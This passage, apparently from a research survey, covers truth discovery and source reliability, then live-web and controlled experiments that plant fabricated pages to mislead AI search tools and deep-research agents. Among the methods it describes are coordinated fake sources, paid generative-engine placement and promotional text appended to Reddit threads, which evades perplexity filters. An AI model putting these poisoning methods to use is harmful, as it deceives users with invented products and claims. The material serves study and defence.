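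False stories spread this way. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time.

Copying also distorts the accuracy estimates. When the five copies win, the update rule raises their estimated accuracy and lowers that of the three correct sites, so the copies have even more influence on the next question. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) simulated a set of sources in which 80% were copiers, and found that weighting sources by accuracy while ignoring the copying gave worse results than counting votes.

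### Detecting copies from shared errors

*Integrating Conflicting Data* also describes a way to detect unrecorded copying. Independent sources may give the same true answer, but they seldom make the same mistake, because there are many ways to be wrong. A shared mistake therefore suggests copying, as it does when two exam papers contain the same odd error.

We can calculate how strong this evidence is from the model. The table assumes two sources that are each right 80% of the time, ten possible false answers per question, and a copier that takes 80% of its answers from the original.

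| Answers from two sources | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 0.640 | 0.768 | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | Multiplied by 40 |
| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | Divided by 5 |

The paper's main example has five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. Only Source 1 is right about all of them. Source 3 is wrong about three, and Sources 4 and 5 copied from it, with Source 5 adding another error. A simple vote picks the wrong employer for three of the five people. Sources 3 and 4 share two true answers and three false ones. Using the factors in the table, this multiplies the odds that one copied the other by about 94,000. Sources 1 and 2 share three true answers and differ on two, which divides their odds of copying by about 14.

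This calculation assumes that the true answers are already known. In practice they are not, so the algorithm alternates again, this time between detecting copies and choosing answers. In the first round, it gives an 87% chance that Sources 1 and 2 are connected, because they agree so often. Once it has chosen provisional answers, the chance falls to 18%, because the two sources share only correct ones. For Sources 3, 4 and 5, it stays at 97% or more. The algorithm has to allow for copying from the first round. Otherwise the copied answers would win the first vote, and the sources' shared errors, which are the best evidence of copying, would be counted as shared truths.

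A suspected copier keeps part of its vote because it may have checked some of the answers itself. If copying is certain and a copier takes 80% of its answers from others, the five copies of the false page together count as 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + 0.0016, or about 1.25 votes. The odds then favor the three independent pages by about 640 to 1.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 computer-science books. They checked the results against the covers of 100 of those books.

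| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| Accuracy of sources only | 79% |
| Copying only | 83% |
| Accuracy and copying | 87% |
| Accuracy, copying and similarity between answers | 89% |

Among 2,916 pairs of shops with at least ten books in common, the algorithm classified 508 as connected. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) report in *Data Fusion*, a shorter account of the same work, that a vote among the ten most-copied shops got only 58% of the author lists right. Large shops that others copy can therefore make many mistakes, which is another reason not to use popularity as a measure of accuracy.

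The 2009 paper also tested deliberate deception by adding groups of fake sources to a simulation with 25 other sources, only five of which were independent. All the fake sources gave the same invented answer to one question. If they copied one another on everything else too, even 1,000 of them could not get the invented answer accepted. But six were enough when they copied only half of their other answers and picked the rest at random, which made them look independent. Four were enough when the fake source that the others copied was right about everything except the target question. Getting five invented answers accepted this way took more than 700 fake sources.

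The paper concludes that its models prevent falsification in most cases. But changing 50 answers took no more than 100 of the fakes that copied only half of their other answers, and planting a single false claim takes only a handful. Four websites are cheap to set up and easy to fill with true facts copied from an encyclopedia.

Copy detection has other limits. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the shared-error principle becomes ineffective when sources copy from a good source, because there are few errors to share. It also notes that several sources may copy from the same original, or from sources that are themselves copies, which is more complex than direct copying. Detection still worked well in such cases in the 2009 simulations, because indirect copiers share many errors. But the simulated sources all answered the same questions, while two real websites may have only a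 few questions in common.

The number of comparisons is another obstacle. There are about 385,000 pairs to compare among 877 bookshops, but there would be about 16 trillion among 5.6 million websites. The method in *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) cut the computing time by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on structured data. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong and colleagues still called scaling these techniques to billions of web sources an open problem. They leave sites that scrape others to future work, so their model treats those sites as independent.

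### Agreement and trusted reference data

People can coordinate false answers without copying each other, so even perfect copy detection would not catch every false answer. An algorithm that sees only the answers may not be able to tell whether sources agree because they are right or because their operators planned it.

For yes-or-no questions, two opposite accounts of which sources are reliable can fit the data equally well. If some sources have an accuracy of 0.9 and others 0.2, swapping the true and false answers to every question and changing the accuracies to 0.1 and 0.8 gives the observed answers exactly the same probability. More data of the same kind therefore cannot settle which version is correct. When there are more possible answers, the model is biased toward sources that agree closely, because it treats errors as random, and this favors coordinated groups.

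The alternating procedure then makes the bias worse. Suppose the operators of five sites agree to give the same false answers to 100 questions, while three honest sites give the true ones. If every site starts with an accuracy of 0.8 and each question has ten possible false answers, the first round gives the false answers a probability of 99.94%. The update then sets the accuracy of the five coordinated sites to 0.9994 and that of the three honest sites to 0.0006, and later rounds make these values more extreme. Copy detection might flag sites that never disagree, but their operators can vary the answers they don't care about, as the six fake sources did in the 2009 test.

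*SmartMTD* (Fang, 2017) models two kinds of relationship between sources to detect "malicious agreement", and allows questions to have several true answers. Better models of this kind can catch more colluding groups, but a method that uses only the sources' answers still has the yes-or-no ambiguity.

Trusted reference data can keep the five coordinated sites from outvoting the three honest ones. Suppose someone has checked 20 of the 100 answers by other means, and the coordinated sites got all 20 wrong while the honest sites got them all right. We can then start with cautious accuracy estimates of 0.1 for the coordinated sites and 0.9 for the honest ones. Each vote from an honest site now counts as a factor of 90, and each vote from a coordinated site as a factor of 1.1. On each of the 80 unchecked questions, the odds favor the honest sites' answer by about 430,000 to 1.

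The Google researchers checked the extracted facts against Freebase, a collaboratively built database. They counted a fact as true if Freebase contained it, and as false if Freebase had only other answers to the same question. This let them label 26% of the extracted facts. They labelled another 20% as false because the facts broke basic rules, for example by giving an athlete's weight as more than 1,000 pounds. They used these labels to set the starting accuracies.

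Reference data reduced the average squared error of the method's probabilities from 0.105 to 0.054. Only 11.5% of the labelled facts were true, so giving every fact a probability of 11.5% would produce an error of about 0.10. By this measure, the basic version without reference data was no more accurate than a constant guess, although it ranked true facts above false ones much better than chance. A version that pooled small sources did slightly better, with an error of 0.090. Freebase also supplied more than half of the evaluation labels, so the gain from reference data is probably smaller for facts that Freebase does not cover.

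Checking sources against reference data identifies those that are often wrong, but it can't catch a source whose only false claim is about something the data doesn't cover. Someone who knows what the data covers can get those facts right and put a false claim elsewhere. Some mathematical guarantees for learning from mostly bad data, discussed later, also depend on a small trusted set and have a similar limit.

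### Source reliability for language models

*Knowledge-Based Trust* needed special programs to turn pages into facts. A language model can read the pages directly, so the same approach is possible for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model retrieves documents and bases its answer on them. Standard RAG chooses documents by their relevance to the question, regardless of who wrote them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system called RA-RAG that first estimates how reliable each source is.

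RA-RAG keeps the documents from each source separate. Before the system is put into use, its language model answers a set of cross-checking questions, such as "What causes COVID-19?", once per source, using only that source's documents. If a source has nothing relevant, the model should answer "I don't know". Models often answer from memory instead, so a filter replaces any answer that the documents do not support. Without the filter, a source could gain or lose credit for something it never published, the same kind of error as Program 5's misreading of page 1. Another program groups answers that mean the same thing in different words.

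The system then takes a weighted majority vote on each question. Every source starts with a weight of 1, and the answer with the highest total weight wins. A source's estimated reliability $w$ is the share of its answers that matched the winners, excluding "I don't know" answers. With $N$ sources, its new weight is $Nw-1$, and the system repeats the vote. For nine sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1, while 0.1 gives −0.1, so the least reliable sources count slightly against their own answers. Once the weights are stable, the system answers users' questions by consulting sources in order of reliability until four of them have provided something relevant.

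Hwang and colleagues tested the system on nine sources in what they call an "adversary-hammer" setting. Each source was either a hammer, which was right 90% of the time, or an adversary, which was right 10% of the time. Each had documents on 60% of the questions. The system estimated the sources' reliability from 200 questions, and the researchers tested it on 1,400 others. The results below are for Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

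| Correct answers | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries | 7 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 61.2% | 50.3% | 40.9% | 29.4% |
| Unweighted majority vote | 74.0% | 68.6% | 55.7% | 32.7% |
| RA-RAG | 73.7% | 71.7% | 67.2% | 55.8% |
| Weighted vote with the true reliabilities | 74.5% | 71.9% | 67.0% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG was almost exactly as accurate as a system given the sources' true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources were adversaries. Its accuracy still fell as adversaries replaced reliable sources, but mostly because fewer sources had the right answer, not because it estimated their reliability poorly.

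Cross-checking works here even when most of the sources are bad, because the researchers built the test in a way that spreads out the wrong answers. They generated nine wrong answers to each question, and each source that was due to be wrong picked one at random. With seven adversaries, a typical question gets 3.9 votes for wrong answers, nearly all of them from the adversaries, or about 0.4 votes for each wrong answer. The true answer gets about 1.5 votes, partly because even adversaries are sometimes right. It usually wins the first round, and the weights improve from there.

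If the seven adversaries had all chosen the same wrong answer, that answer would have had about 3.8 votes against 1.5. The first round would then have rated the adversaries as reliable and the hammers as unreliable, as in the example of the five coordinated sites. The adversary-hammer results show that RA-RAG can cope with many unreliable sources, but not with coordinated ones. A group of pages written to support one another would be worse than this setting, which the researchers describe as a worst case. A later section covers tests in which deep-research agents face such pages.

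A revised version of the paper also tests the reliability estimates on real people. The researchers collected two politicians' claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, and 244 posts from January 2025 by an X account that shares breaking news. GPT-4o-mini used the top 20 Google News results for each claim to judge whether it was true.

| Source | True share of claims | Estimated share | Claims judged correctly | Score for always giving the commoner verdict |
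|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 16.5% | 17.5% | 94.9% | 83.5% |
| Politician B | 60.6% | 53.9% | 93.2% | 60.6% |
| Account on X | 73.8% | 66.0% | 79.5% | 73.8% |

The estimates are close for all three, but individual judgments about the X account were only about six points better than calling every post true. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of other sources on recent news. The politicians' claims were easier to judge because there was plenty of public information about them, which may well have included the fact-checks. An agent usually needs the most help with claims that nobody has checked yet, and this method has the least information about those.

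The researchers acknowledge that the system is also weak on specialised topics, and that it estimates reliability in advance, so a reliable account keeps its high weight after somebody hacks it. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that updates its scores after every question. Each source has one score for usefulness and another for reliability. This system picks sources at random, favouring more useful ones, then retrieves documents from them and writes an answer. It then scores the documents it used, sentence by sentence, and adjusts the scores of their sources.

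Regular updates let the system respond when a source gets worse. But a source with a low usefulness score is seldom picked, so it has few chances to recover from an unlucky start, much like the shopping assistant that stopped looking beyond Amazon. Storing the scores on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, helps prevent tampering but doesn't make the scores correct.

Some later work drops the estimation altogether. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, have the designer assign a fixed reliability value $\lambda$ to each type of source, and multiply it by the document's similarity to the question:

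$$\text{score}(q,d)=\text{sim}(q,d)\times\lambda(s)$$

If a medical journal has a value of 1 and a personal blog has 0.5, a blog post has to be twice as similar to the question as a journal article to get the same rank. On a collection of 120 health documents, this weighting raised the share of suitable documents among the top five results from 48% to 72%.

Coordinated sites cannot raise a fixed value by agreeing with one another, as they can with cross-checking. A fixed value is also easy to understand and takes almost no computation. But the test covered only cases in which metadata identified the low-credibility sources. The value also does not assess individual documents, so a fabricated paper on a site that the designer rated highly would keep its full score.

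## An invented eye disease and other fakes planted on the live web

In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, posted fabricated papers on a site where scientists share their research. The papers described bixonimania, an eye disease that she and her team had invented. She wanted to know whether language models would filter out something obviously false.

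### Bixonimania

Bixonimania supposedly gives people sore eyes and dark eyelids if they spend too long in front of screens. In the Scientific American podcast interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said she invented a researcher and a university to make the disease look credible to AI models, which she expected to give weight to named researchers at universities. She also wanted mentions on blogs, because web crawlers collect those. The team published two posts on the blogging site Medium, starting in March 2024. Two preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, followed on 26 April and 6 May.

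Anyone who read the preprints could tell they were fake. One contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means roughly "lying loser", and neither his university nor its city exists. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the listed funders included the Sideshow Bob Foundation. The disease's name is also wrong for an eye condition, because only psychiatry uses the ending "-mania".

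Chatbots described the disease as real anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in Nature, lists replies from April 2024 in which Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini said too much blue light causes it. Some of the questions named the disease, while others only mentioned discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described symptoms without the name, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis or allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

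She designed the experiment to show how text gets into training data. But the chatbots' April replies came at most six weeks after the first blog post, and companies rarely retrain a model that quickly, so the chatbots probably found the pages through live search. Later replies could have drawn on either training data or live search.

The disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, Cureus, in November 2024. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at an Indian hospital, describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cites one of the preprints. Cureus retracted the article 16 months later, on 30 March 2026. According to the notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), the editors lost confidence in the work's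 accuracy and provenance because it contained three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The article's authors disagreed with the decision.

Osmanovic Thunström believes that the article made language models more likely to treat the disease as real. She offered no measurements, but an agent that weights sources by type would respond this way. With the fixed reliability values from the earlier example, the credibility of bixonimania's best source doubled when the disease moved from blogs to a medical journal. But the journal article repeated the preprint's claim, and no doctor had seen a patient with the disease, so the article should not have made the agent more confident that it was real.

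After Nature described the experiment in April 2026, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. The experiment shows that chatbots can present a planted disease as real, but not how often they do, because nobody systematically counted their correct and incorrect answers.

### A hot-dog contest that never took place

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tried something similar with a single page on his personal website. The page ranked the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, based on an invented contest in South Dakota, and put Germain first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking. He described the test in another podcast interview, Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reported that the effort took about 20 minutes and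 that Google's data showed almost no searches for the topic.

Germain had also written a page about traffic officers who are good at hula-hooping. During the interview, the podcast's host searched for the subject. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, described Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, an officer Germain had invented, as using hoops to direct traffic.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then published a page naming herself the champion of a later contest, but the tool she asked about it still named Germain. He told Scientific American that the likely reason was the number of pages repeating his claim. These now included his own page, several blog posts and his BBC article exposing it. If he is right, the search tool counted an article debunking the claim as support for it. The BBC article cannot explain his success on the first day, however, because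 it did not yet exist.

Google reworded its spam policies on 15 May 2026 to define spam as including attempts to manipulate the generative AI responses in its search results. It said it wanted to make clear that the policies cover all of Google Search. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on search advertising, the change clarified existing rules and added no new ones. The policy gives Google grounds to exclude a page like Germain's, but Google still has to notice it, and a single false article on a real journalist's website looks much like his other articles.

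### An invented protocol and ten search tools

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a controlled version of these tests in March and April 2026. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, began by asking ten AI search tools 120 ordinary questions and recording which sites they cited. Each tool cited certain sites more often than others. The 20 sites that DeepSeek cited most received 20.5% of its citations, while the top 20 for Baidu's tool Wenxin received 70.8%. Almost a quarter of Wenxin's citations went to sites that Baidu owns, about 14 times the share those sites received from other tools.

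Many frequently cited sites let strangers publish. The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms behind such sites, and neither step was difficult on 15 of them. On 18 platforms, review took minutes or there was no visible review.

The researchers then invented the Cactus Gravity Protocol. According to a fake white paper, it reduced cavitation, the formation of vapour bubbles, in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. Before the researchers published anything about the protocol, none of the ten tools gave a substantive answer about it. The researchers chose nine platforms that the tools often cited and that accepted their posts, and published an article about the protocol on each. Each article contained details that appeared nowhere else, such as the 94.7% figure, so the researchers could recognise them later. They then asked every tool five questions a day for a week.

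Eight of the ten tools cited the articles within seven days. The table shows how many of each tool's answers cited them, out of at most 35. The last two columns cover only the answers from each tool's first citation onward.

| Tool | Answers citing a planted article | Share after first citation | Answers repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 30 | 86% | 23 |
| Grok | 30 | 94% | 17 |
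| Wenxin | 16 | 64% | 12 |
| Google AI | 15 | 45% | 2 |
| Kimi | 13 | 65% | 10 |
| Perplexity | 13 | 37% | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 7 | 35% | 2 |
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen | 0 | – | – |

The percentages are high partly because they leave out the days before a tool found the articles. Yuanbao's 100%, for example, comes from five answers. Over the whole week, the ten tools together cited the articles in 129 of at most 350 answers, a little under two in five.

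A tool can also cite a page without using its content. Perplexity cited the articles 13 times and never repeated an invented detail. Repeating a detail doesn't mean endorsing it either. The researchers searched the answers for the invented details, so an answer that quoted the 94.7% figure and called it unconfirmed would still count as repeating it.

Planted articles on two other topics quoted an invented report on whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years and described an invented ergonomic keyboard. Only three of the ten tools cited the articles on either topic, in 16 answers about programmers and 31 about the keyboard. They repeated invented details in seven answers across both topics.

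People had already written a lot about AI and programming jobs, so the tools had many other pages to cite. The keyboard was as new to the web as the protocol, but the questions about it were about choosing and buying a product, which pages about real keyboards could help answer. Competition from existing pages would explain both results, but Liu and colleagues caution that the topics also differed in other ways, so they cannot isolate the cause.

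The Cactus Gravity Protocol's success carried over to other invented topics. The researchers made up ten more, including a snack shop, a theme park and a stall that sells soy milk at night, and published three posts about each. For nine of the ten topics, at least one tool cited the posts. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the tools apparently misread. DeepSeek didn't cite the posts on any of the ten topics. Across all 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% contained an invented detail.

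Taking down a fake does not immediately remove it from chatbot answers. After the eleventh day, the researchers deleted all their articles on the original three topics. Doubao still cited the protocol articles on each of the next four days, probably from stored copies. An agent that reads such a copy may be unable to tell that the author withdrew the original.

### Forty posts that no tool cited

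Germain needed only one page on a personal site, but that approach failed in one of the Fudan experiments. Liu and colleagues wrote a pair of articles about each of five obscure travel destinations. The articles in each pair had the same structure and length but gave conflicting details. The researchers published one on a platform that the tools often cited and the other on a platform that the tools seldom or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited platform appeared in an answer first.

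The researchers then added more posts on the losing side to see how many it would take. In the best case, one tool picked up the material after 20 posts. In the worst case, the researchers put 40 posts on a WordPress site they hosted themselves, and no tool cited any of them within a week.

The results probably differed because of what else the tools could find. Germain's was presumably the only page about hot-dog-eating technology journalists, so a tool that searched for them had little else to use. The WordPress posts were about a real place, and the researchers had themselves put a rival article on a favoured platform. Notopoulos also faced competition when she challenged Germain, because other pages already answered the question. Germain's site may also have been better established in search engines than the WordPress one.

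None of this is certain, because the two tests used different questions and counted success differently. Liu and colleagues did not run a direct comparison, which would have put the same invented topic on a personal site and on a favoured platform at separate times, with no rival page in either case.

The researchers tested how much publishing more articles on a favoured platform increases citations. They invented six pieces of equipment, including a power backpack and a helmet, and published between one and 20 articles about each on Sohu, a Chinese news site. Across the ten tools, the single article about the backpack received 24 citations, while the 20 articles about a brain chip received 128, only about five times as many, although the topics differed too. A publisher with a limited budget would do better to choose the right platform than to write more articles.

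### Paid placement

Companies already sell this service as generative engine optimization (GEO). To see how it works, Liu and colleagues paid a Chinese vendor $14 to promote PedoSAT, a medical imaging technique they had made up. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had placed 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts that had previously promoted unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. This was a single purchase that reached one tool, so it is weak evidence of how often such services succeed.

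In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an existing network of this kind. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. Those accounts also promoted other clients, and searching for these clients' names led the researchers to more accounts and more clients. They counted an account as part of the network if it showed signs of coordination, such as promoting several clients, sharing titles with another account, or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

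This procedure found 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms. The researchers analysed 1,985 of them, which had published 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. They inferred which accounts belonged to the network. In a manual check, about 92% of the accounts that the rule selected did belong, and the rule found about 92% of the accounts that belonged. The labels for individual articles are less certain, because only 11% of the promotional articles name an identified client in the title.

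Most of the articles advertise real products. Many rank brands to answer a buyer's question, such as which liver-support tablets are best, and put the client first. On the network's main accounts on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, such rankings grew from 16% of promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025. The accounts present themselves as news outlets or experts, though the typical one on Bilibili has nine followers. A ranking like this is fabricated data if it reports a comparison that nobody made.

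In October 2026 the researchers asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, the kind of questions that these articles answer. Of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve, between 4.5% and 20% came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by known network accounts. The higher figure also counts copies on other sites and any page that mentions the client, including genuine coverage. The network had targeted these questions, so neither figure describes AI search in general.

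In a larger set of questions, eight of the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the category's leading brand in 68%. Tang and colleagues treat this as an association, since an assistant might have named some of these clients anyway. Wenxin's answers about road bikes are better evidence of influence. When the researchers asked it to rank road bike makers, two of its three answers used the slogan "one king and four queens", with one of the network's clients as king. Network accounts had published 1,185 articles naming that client, and 51 of the 98 references behind Wenxin's answers had the brand or the slogan in their titles.

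An agent that checked these pages one at a time would be very unlikely to notice the network, because each page reads like an ordinary article. Shared titles and closely timed posts reveal the network, much as shared errors reveal copying between bookshops. But a search agent usually sees only the few pages it has retrieved, not the publishing history of the accounts behind them.

### The Pravda network and data voids

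The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, publishes millions of articles a year, many copied from Russian state media and Telegram channels. Few people read them, which led some researchers to suspect that the articles are meant for language models.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and reported that they repeated the claims 33% of the time. A study of four chatbots, published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, found that only 5% of their answers repeated disinformation. It also found that 8% of the answers referred to sites in the network, usually with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. The study attributed these references to *data voids*, or topics with few good pages, and found little evidence that the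 network had manipulated the models.

The two rates don't directly measure the same thing. NewsGuard asked each question in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to spread it would. The last two are likely to draw out more false answers than ordinary use would. The Misinformation Review study was small and used different questions and fewer chatbots. Neither rate measures how often people in general receive Pravda's claims from a chatbot.

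The planted-page tests mostly support the data-void explanation. The formula in *Knowledge-Based Trust* shows why. With the same values as in the earlier examples, it gives a planted answer an 80% probability of being correct if no other page answers the question, but only 2.4% if two genuine pages agree on a different answer.

Inventing a subject gives a forger an even greater advantage than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that one of the possible answers is true, but "What causes bixonimania?" has no true answer. Before the hoax became known, doctors had no reason to publish pages stating that the disease did not exist, so nothing contradicted the preprints. An agent therefore has to consider that the subject it is researching may not exist, even when every page it finds describes it as real.

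Data voids and manipulation can also both explain the same case. Osmanovic Thunström, Germain and the Fudan researchers each created a void by inventing a subject, then filled it themselves. A propagandist can do the same with an invented scandal about a little-known official.

Data voids do not explain every case. The road-bike makers in the Chinese network's articles compete with well-known brands, and plenty of pages discuss them all. The network seems to have succeeded there by publishing for years on platforms that the assistants already favour. The Pravda network also publishes in bulk, but the low rates in the Misinformation Review study suggest that chatbots do not favour its sites similarly.

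An agent could hold back from using what it finds on a subject when all of it is recent and comes from one or two sources. This rule would have caught bixonimania in April 2024 and the Cactus Gravity Protocol in its first week. But it would also make the agent doubt the first report of a real disease, which starts out with just as few pages. To tell the two apart, the agent would have to look at the evidence in the report itself. For bixonimania, reading the paper would have been enough, because one sentence said the paper was made up.

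## Deep-research agents tested with planted pages

The live-web tests recorded what AI tools answered, but not what the tools did between finding a page and repeating it. To see that, researchers run an agent on their own computers and plant false text in its search results. Nobody else can come across this text, and the researchers can ask the same question with and without it.

### Where an agent could stop a false page

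In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted documents claiming that mainstream magnetic fusion had failed and that sonofusion, a technique based on sound waves, was taking over. They then asked an agent about the current status of commercial nuclear fusion. A deep-research agent handles such a question in five stages and could stop the planted documents at any of them.

| Stage | What the agent does | How it could stop the planted documents |
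|---|---|---|
| Planning | Runs a first search and splits the question into sub-questions | Drop a sub-question that strays from what the user asked |
| Searching | Looks for pages on each sub-question | Skip sites where anyone can post |
| Reading | Opens pages and notes what they claim | Check the claims elsewhere |
| Combining | Merges the notes from all the sub-questions | Notice that sources conflict, or that several have one origin |
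| Writing | Turns the notes into a report with citations | Leave the claim out or mark it as unconfirmed |

Some agents repeat the first stages several times, using what they have just read to write new sub-questions. A planted document that gets through once can therefore influence later searches. A sub-question about the rise of sonofusion will mostly return the planted documents, because few others describe such a rise. In this test, 77% of the agent's sub-questions followed the planted story.

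### The same few pages

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that running many searches often doesn't protect an agent against a single bad page. The Cornell Tech researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included cancelling a cable subscription, choosing antivirus software and finding a good brunch.

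Between 17% and 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mainly Reddit. On at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-written page for several questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group of product comparisons. Someone who adds a comment to such a page can therefore get it in front of an agent for many related questions without knowing their exact wording.

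Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research are commercial products, and the researchers could see only their citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of Gemini's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI's (3 of 748). The researchers did not try to mislead either product, because that would have meant publishing false text on the real web.

The researchers tested the three open-source agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. For each topic, they invented a product or business, wrote about 130 words promoting it, and added them to the end of up to three Reddit threads that the agent often retrieved. The added words made up 0.5% to 3.9% of all the text the agents retrieved.

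| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that retrieved an altered thread | 35.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Reports citing it, among those runs | 100% | 55.2% | 75.7% |
| Reports naming the invented product, among those runs | 52.5% | 40.6% | 29.7% |
| Reports naming the invented product, among all runs | 18.8% | 30.7% | 18.3% |

The paper's abstract gives the third row as citation rates of 30–53%, but the detailed results show that reports named the product at these rates when the agent had retrieved the added text. Over all runs, the rate was 18–31%, which is still high for so little text. None of the three agents filtered the text within a page, so they took in the added words with the rest. Each invented product was also a data void, like the invented subjects in the live-web tests.

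The topic also affected how often invented claims appeared in reports. In a version of the test that used short search-result snippets, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of the reports whose agents had seen it, depending on the agent. For an invented cryptocurrency, the rate was at most 30% for any agent. The researchers suspect that the model is more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies, but each of these figures is based on few questions.

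After press coverage of a first draft, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements told the researchers that people were already trying this there. The researchers then ran 460 supplement questions, adapted from such forums, through Co-STORM. Following bad advice on this subject can be dangerous. The agent saw text promoting a nonexistent compound in 99 runs, and its report named the compound in 46 of them, or 10% of all the questions.

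### Why anomaly detection failed

Zhang and colleagues tried to detect the planted text with *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Some earlier poisoning attacks used garbled text, which has high perplexity and is easy to filter out. But when the researchers compared 300 altered snippets with 300 ordinary ones of the same length, the altered snippets had lower perplexity, because a language model had written the added text and people on Reddit write less predictably. A filter that removed high-perplexity text would therefore have thrown out real posts and kept the planted ones.

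Reversing the filter to flag unusually smooth text would not help much. Given one altered and one ordinary snippet, the best of three detectors would pick the altered one 67.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A reversed filter would also penalise people who write well or use a chatbot to polish their posts.

The researchers also looked for signs of manipulation in the finished reports. A report with the planted product resembled the clean report on the same question more than clean reports on different questions within a topic resembled each other. This comparison is lenient, because reports on the same question should be more alike. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have given a better baseline. Manipulation is probably still hard to detect from the finished report, because one added recommendation leaves most of the text unchanged, and in practice an agent has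 no clean version to compare with.

Blocking user-written sites altogether did stop the attack. When the researchers blocked eight such sites for Co-STORM, the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and a grading model's score for report quality fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The drop in quality is small, but the researchers argue that such scores don't measure the value of first-hand experience. This is plausible for a question about how to cancel a subscription, because other customers may know more than the company admits. The eight-site list also leaves out many other sites that accept posts from strangers, such as Sohu in the Fudan tests.

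### One false claim, presented in three ways

In March 2026 a Chinese consumer-protection programme got several chatbots to recommend a fitness tracker that did not exist. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) recreated this problem under controlled conditions. They collected 72,039 real web pages and added 770 pages about 154 invented brands of sunscreen, power banks, children's shoes and other goods. Ten agents then answered 120 shopping questions in Chinese. For each question, an agent could search the collection and open pages for up to ten rounds.

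The researchers made three versions of the planted pages, with the same brands, false claims and number of pages. In the first version, the claim appears as a bare assertion, typically in a personal or forum post. In the second, it is part of an ordinary-looking guide, ranking or review. In the third, several pages support it with invented ratings, certificates, test reports and customer feedback.

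The table shows how often an agent recommended an invented brand in its final answer after coming across it. Even a weak recommendation, such as "worth considering", counts. The last three columns cover agents given extra instructions to be cautious, which are described below.

| Model | Bare assertion | Natural context | Fabricated corroboration | Bare, with caution | Context, with caution | Corroboration, with caution |
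|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 19.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 24.2% | 18.8% |
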